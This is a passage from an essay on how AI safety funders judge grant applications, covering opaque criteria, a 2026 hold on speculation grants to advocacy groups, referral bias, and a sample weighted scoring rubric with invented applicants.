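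He contrasted this with the letters he received. Open Philanthropy praised his group's thinking on policy but doubted its political aptitude. It also said the group's counterfactual impact did not clear its bar for lobbying organisations, which is especially high because tax rules make donors scarce. The letter contained no scores and no explanation of where the bar was. Longview wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities than its donors could fund. Open Philanthropy did publish criteria for governance grants, including track record, strategic judgement and cost-effectiveness, but it weighed them "holistically". An applicant can't do much with a doubt about its political aptitude without knowing whether it came from a dozen interviews or a single meeting.

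Grantmakers gave several replies:

- One feared that targets would invite gaming, for example by groups that book hundreds of meetings with junior congressional staff.
- A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any functional fund had formal criteria, and said that his fund deliberately employed people with different principles.
- Another manager had once liked the idea of scoring projects by the risk they avert per dollar, but had come to think that correct estimates were too difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on qualitative judgement.
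- A fourth grantmaker wrote that few competent people want the job full-time, and that assessing a part-timer takes as long as assessing anyone else.

Green-Lowe answered the first objection by proposing to score the quality of meetings as well as the number, and to keep adding factors until the rubric fits. This would make gaming harder, but somebody has to judge whether a meeting was good, and each new factor means more forms. His comparison with shelters also makes the method look better than it is. An inspector can see whether a bed is clean and occupied, and the shelter largely controls both, but no advocacy group controls a vote in Congress.

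Many foundations use written criteria. At the Long-Term Future Fund, managers scored each application from −5 to +5, and the fund approved those with an average above a threshold, which was 2.9 at one point. But neither an applicant nor the fund can tell from a single overall score whether the managers objected to the plan, the people or advocacy in general.

His answer to the third reply is the weakest part of his case. He argued that grantmakers who can't estimate a project's effect even to within an order of magnitude should stop choosing between projects and fund every plausible one in the best category, which he thought was advocacy. But they would need the same kind of estimate to know which category is best, and it would be at least as uncertain.

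The funders have moved somewhat closer to his position on staffing. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, shortly after its final decision on his group, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist that June. EA Funds has since closed the Long-Term Future Fund and launched a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team.

Green-Lowe's case for written criteria seems much stronger than his case that they would move money to advocacy. Former researchers could easily write a rubric that rewards publications and academic references. The main advantage of such a rubric would be that advocates could see the weights and argue with them. If Hesselberg and colleagues are right about grant reviewers, though, written criteria would reduce disagreement only slightly.

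### The hold on advance grants in 2026

Lobbying is time-sensitive, so a late grant can be almost as bad for an advocacy group as a refusal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants were meant to prevent such delays by paying applicants before the slow main round. In 2022, the fund gave about 20 volunteers a combined budget of around $4 million for these grants, according to its *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*.

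Oliver Habryka told Chen that in 2026 the fund blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations. He said about 25 groups had in effect been told to expect the money and had come to rely on it, then learnt that they would not get it through those grants. He guessed that the delayed grants totalled $5 million or $6 million, but said the figure could be anywhere from $3 million to $10 million. His general account is more reliable than these numbers, because he was planning a rival platform at the time and the conversation is recorded partly in an AI-edited transcript, which Chen warns can distort what the speakers meant.

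A hold could delay a group's funding by months. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, most organisations receive speculation money within a month of approval. Applications for the 2026 main round were due by 22 April, with decisions expected in September and payment by the end of the year. A group that had budgeted for a grant in May might have waited until autumn or later, by which time many state legislatures had finished for the year. A speculation grant also guarantees that an application will be considered in the main round, and over 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one.

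Under the same rules, the Survival and Flourishing Fund invites policy advocacy in a separate climate round and legislative advocacy in an animal-welfare round, so it had no general objection to advocacy. It also expects to give about $1.5 million from the main round to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. The fund expects to distribute $63.64 million in total from that round, far above its estimate of $14 million to $28 million. Its 2025 grant list includes three policy groups that are missing from the 2026 list: the AI Policy Institute, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund. They may not have applied, so their absence is not evidence about the hold.

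Neither the rules nor the list of grants explains the hold. Legal caution is one possible reason, since US law limits how much lobbying charities can do. In *Closing the LTFF*, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund says similar concerns gradually narrowed what the manager was willing to consider, because grants near policy and non-partisan advocacy could be legally complex or put the host charity's reputation at risk.

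A rule against funding a whole category differs from a judgement of merit because a donor can apply it without looking at how well any one group works. For example, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, indicated that it didn't see itself as the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, according to Luke Muehlhauser in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Muehlhauser has worked on AI governance at Coefficient. Donors are entitled to set such limits, but a donor that supplies so much of a field's money should announce them early, so that groups can look elsewhere and people can decide whether to work in that area at all.

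Vague rules can do damage even when donors announce them. Habryka complained that the Survival and Flourishing Fund permanently bars anyone who does something that remotely looks like advocating violence, which he said could include a joke by a fictional character. Few people would object to refusing money to groups that promote violence, but if he describes the rule accurately, cautious applicants will also avoid harmless speech because they can't tell what the rule forbids.

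### Written criteria and personal trust in community work

Community funders often rely on people they know. Any organisation can apply to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but the people who approve its speculation grants are "trusted individuals" chosen by Jaan Tallinn or an adviser to the fund. Some of them are anonymous.

*The Cost of a Closed Loop*, a pseudonymous essay by a product designer who works on AI and animal welfare, describes how such selection can look from outside. She says one AI safety organisation rejected her from its programmes three times in nine months, used a product she had built in its fundraising materials, and then asked her to volunteer as a graphic designer. Another programme rejected her, then reversed the decision without explanation after she asked for feedback. She saw the same people become fellows, then facilitators, then founders. She doesn't name the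 organisations, so readers can't hear their side. They may have had good reasons, but she never learnt them, and without published criteria she couldn't tell whether the rejections were fair.

She also argues that referrals keep the movement male. By her figures it is about 70 per cent male, and three in four people refer candidates of their own gender. If that rate is the same for men and women, the share of referrals that go to men is

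$$0.7 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.60$$

This is lower than 70 per cent, so referrals would slowly make the movement more balanced. But suppose men refer men 85 per cent of the time and women refer women 52 per cent of the time. About three in four referrals would still be to the same gender, but 74 per cent would go to men, making the movement less balanced. Her figures alone therefore don't show which way referrals would shift the balance. A fund could find out for its own referrals by recording who referred whom. Whatever their effect on gender balance, referrals leave out people with no contacts.

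Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that it could be hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. Recusal rules help with the clearest cases. A manager of the Long-Term Future Fund described norms under which grantmakers recuse themselves from decisions about romantic partners, usually about colleagues and housemates, and probably about close friends. Other ties only require disclosure, so two researchers who know and admire each other's work can still recommend each other for grants.

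Published criteria would give outsiders a chance at funding and make favouritism harder to hide, but applications would take up organisers' time. If 100 organisers each spend 20 hours applying for one of ten $30,000 grants, they spend 2,000 hours in total, a full working year for one person. At $40 an hour, that time is worth $80,000, more than a quarter of the grant money. A referral might take a trusted person ten minutes. Professional applicants will also learn the wording that scores well, and organisers who are good with people but bad at filling in forms will lose out.

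The more serious loss from using merit-based criteria is local knowledge. Someone who has shared an office with an organiser for a year knows whether she keeps promises, whether newcomers come back, and whether people avoid her when they are in trouble. Little of this can be recorded on an application form. But such knowledge can also be gossip, and the person it concerns has no chance to reply. A fund can use it more fairly by recording who supplied it and how they know, and by putting any serious allegation to the applicant in a way that protects the source.

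Assessors are especially likely to overlook care and conflict handling. An organiser may spend a week calming a dispute between housemates, or support a researcher who is close to quitting, and have no visible result to report. Counting complaints would make the assessment worse. A community may have no complaints because it has no problems or because its members don't trust anyone enough to complain, and a rise from zero to five may mean that a new contact person is doing her job. An organiser whose grant depended on a low number would also have a reason to discourage reports. Assessors can instead ask for an anonymised account of how the group handled its last serious problem, and talk to a few people who left.

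### A sample rubric

The rubric below is for a funding call for state-level advocacy on AI safety. Assessors score each applicant from 0 to 4 on each line and multiply the score by the line's weight, so the maximum total is 100. The applicants are invented. Millbrook is five years old and employs former legislative aides. Fairlawn is new, and its two founders used to organise tenants.

| Criterion | Weight | What earns a 4 | Millbrook | Fairlawn |
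|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 5 | Names the decision, who makes it and what could change their minds | 2 | 4 |
| Past work | 7 | Outsiders confirm a specific contribution to a law or policy | 4 | 1 |
| Standing | 5 | Neutral officials and at least one opponent find the group honest and useful | 4 | 2 |
| Handling harm | 5 | Shows how it would notice a backlash, and how it dealt with a complaint or conflict | 2 | 4 |
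| Need | 3 | Would not go ahead without this grant | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **25** | | **71** | **69** |

Millbrook wins by 2 points. If the funder had given the plan a weight of 7 and past work a weight of 5, Fairlawn would have won by 75 to 67. Neither set of weights is obviously wrong. The first suits a funder who wants reliable results this year, and the second suits one who wants to bring new people into the field.

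The scores need judgement as well. Suppose Millbrook's 4 for past work rests on its claim to have saved the 72-hour deadline in New York, and the assessor has investigated that claim and put its probability at 50 per cent. A second assessor might reasonably give it a 3, which would cut Millbrook's total to 64 and put Fairlawn ahead. Fairlawn's 1 is also hard to interpret, because its founders would get the same mark whether they were bad at lobbying or had not had time to influence a law.

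A gap of 2 points should therefore count as a tie. The funder could split the money or, better, call two or three more people who took part in the New York talks, since their accounts could change the answer.

Another weakness of adding up points is that a strong record can make up for dangerous conduct. An applicant with a 0 for handling harm and full marks on everything else would still score 80. A funder that finds this unacceptable can set a minimum score for handling harm, say 2, and reject any applicant below it. For a community space, assessors could keep the same structure but replace officials with former members, including some who left unhappy, and give more weight to how the organisers handle conflict.

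Grantmakers should still be able to overrule the total score, as Green-Lowe proposed, as long as they write down why. Once a year, someone outside the team could read those explanations and check how many of the applicants who benefited already knew the grantmaker who overruled the score.
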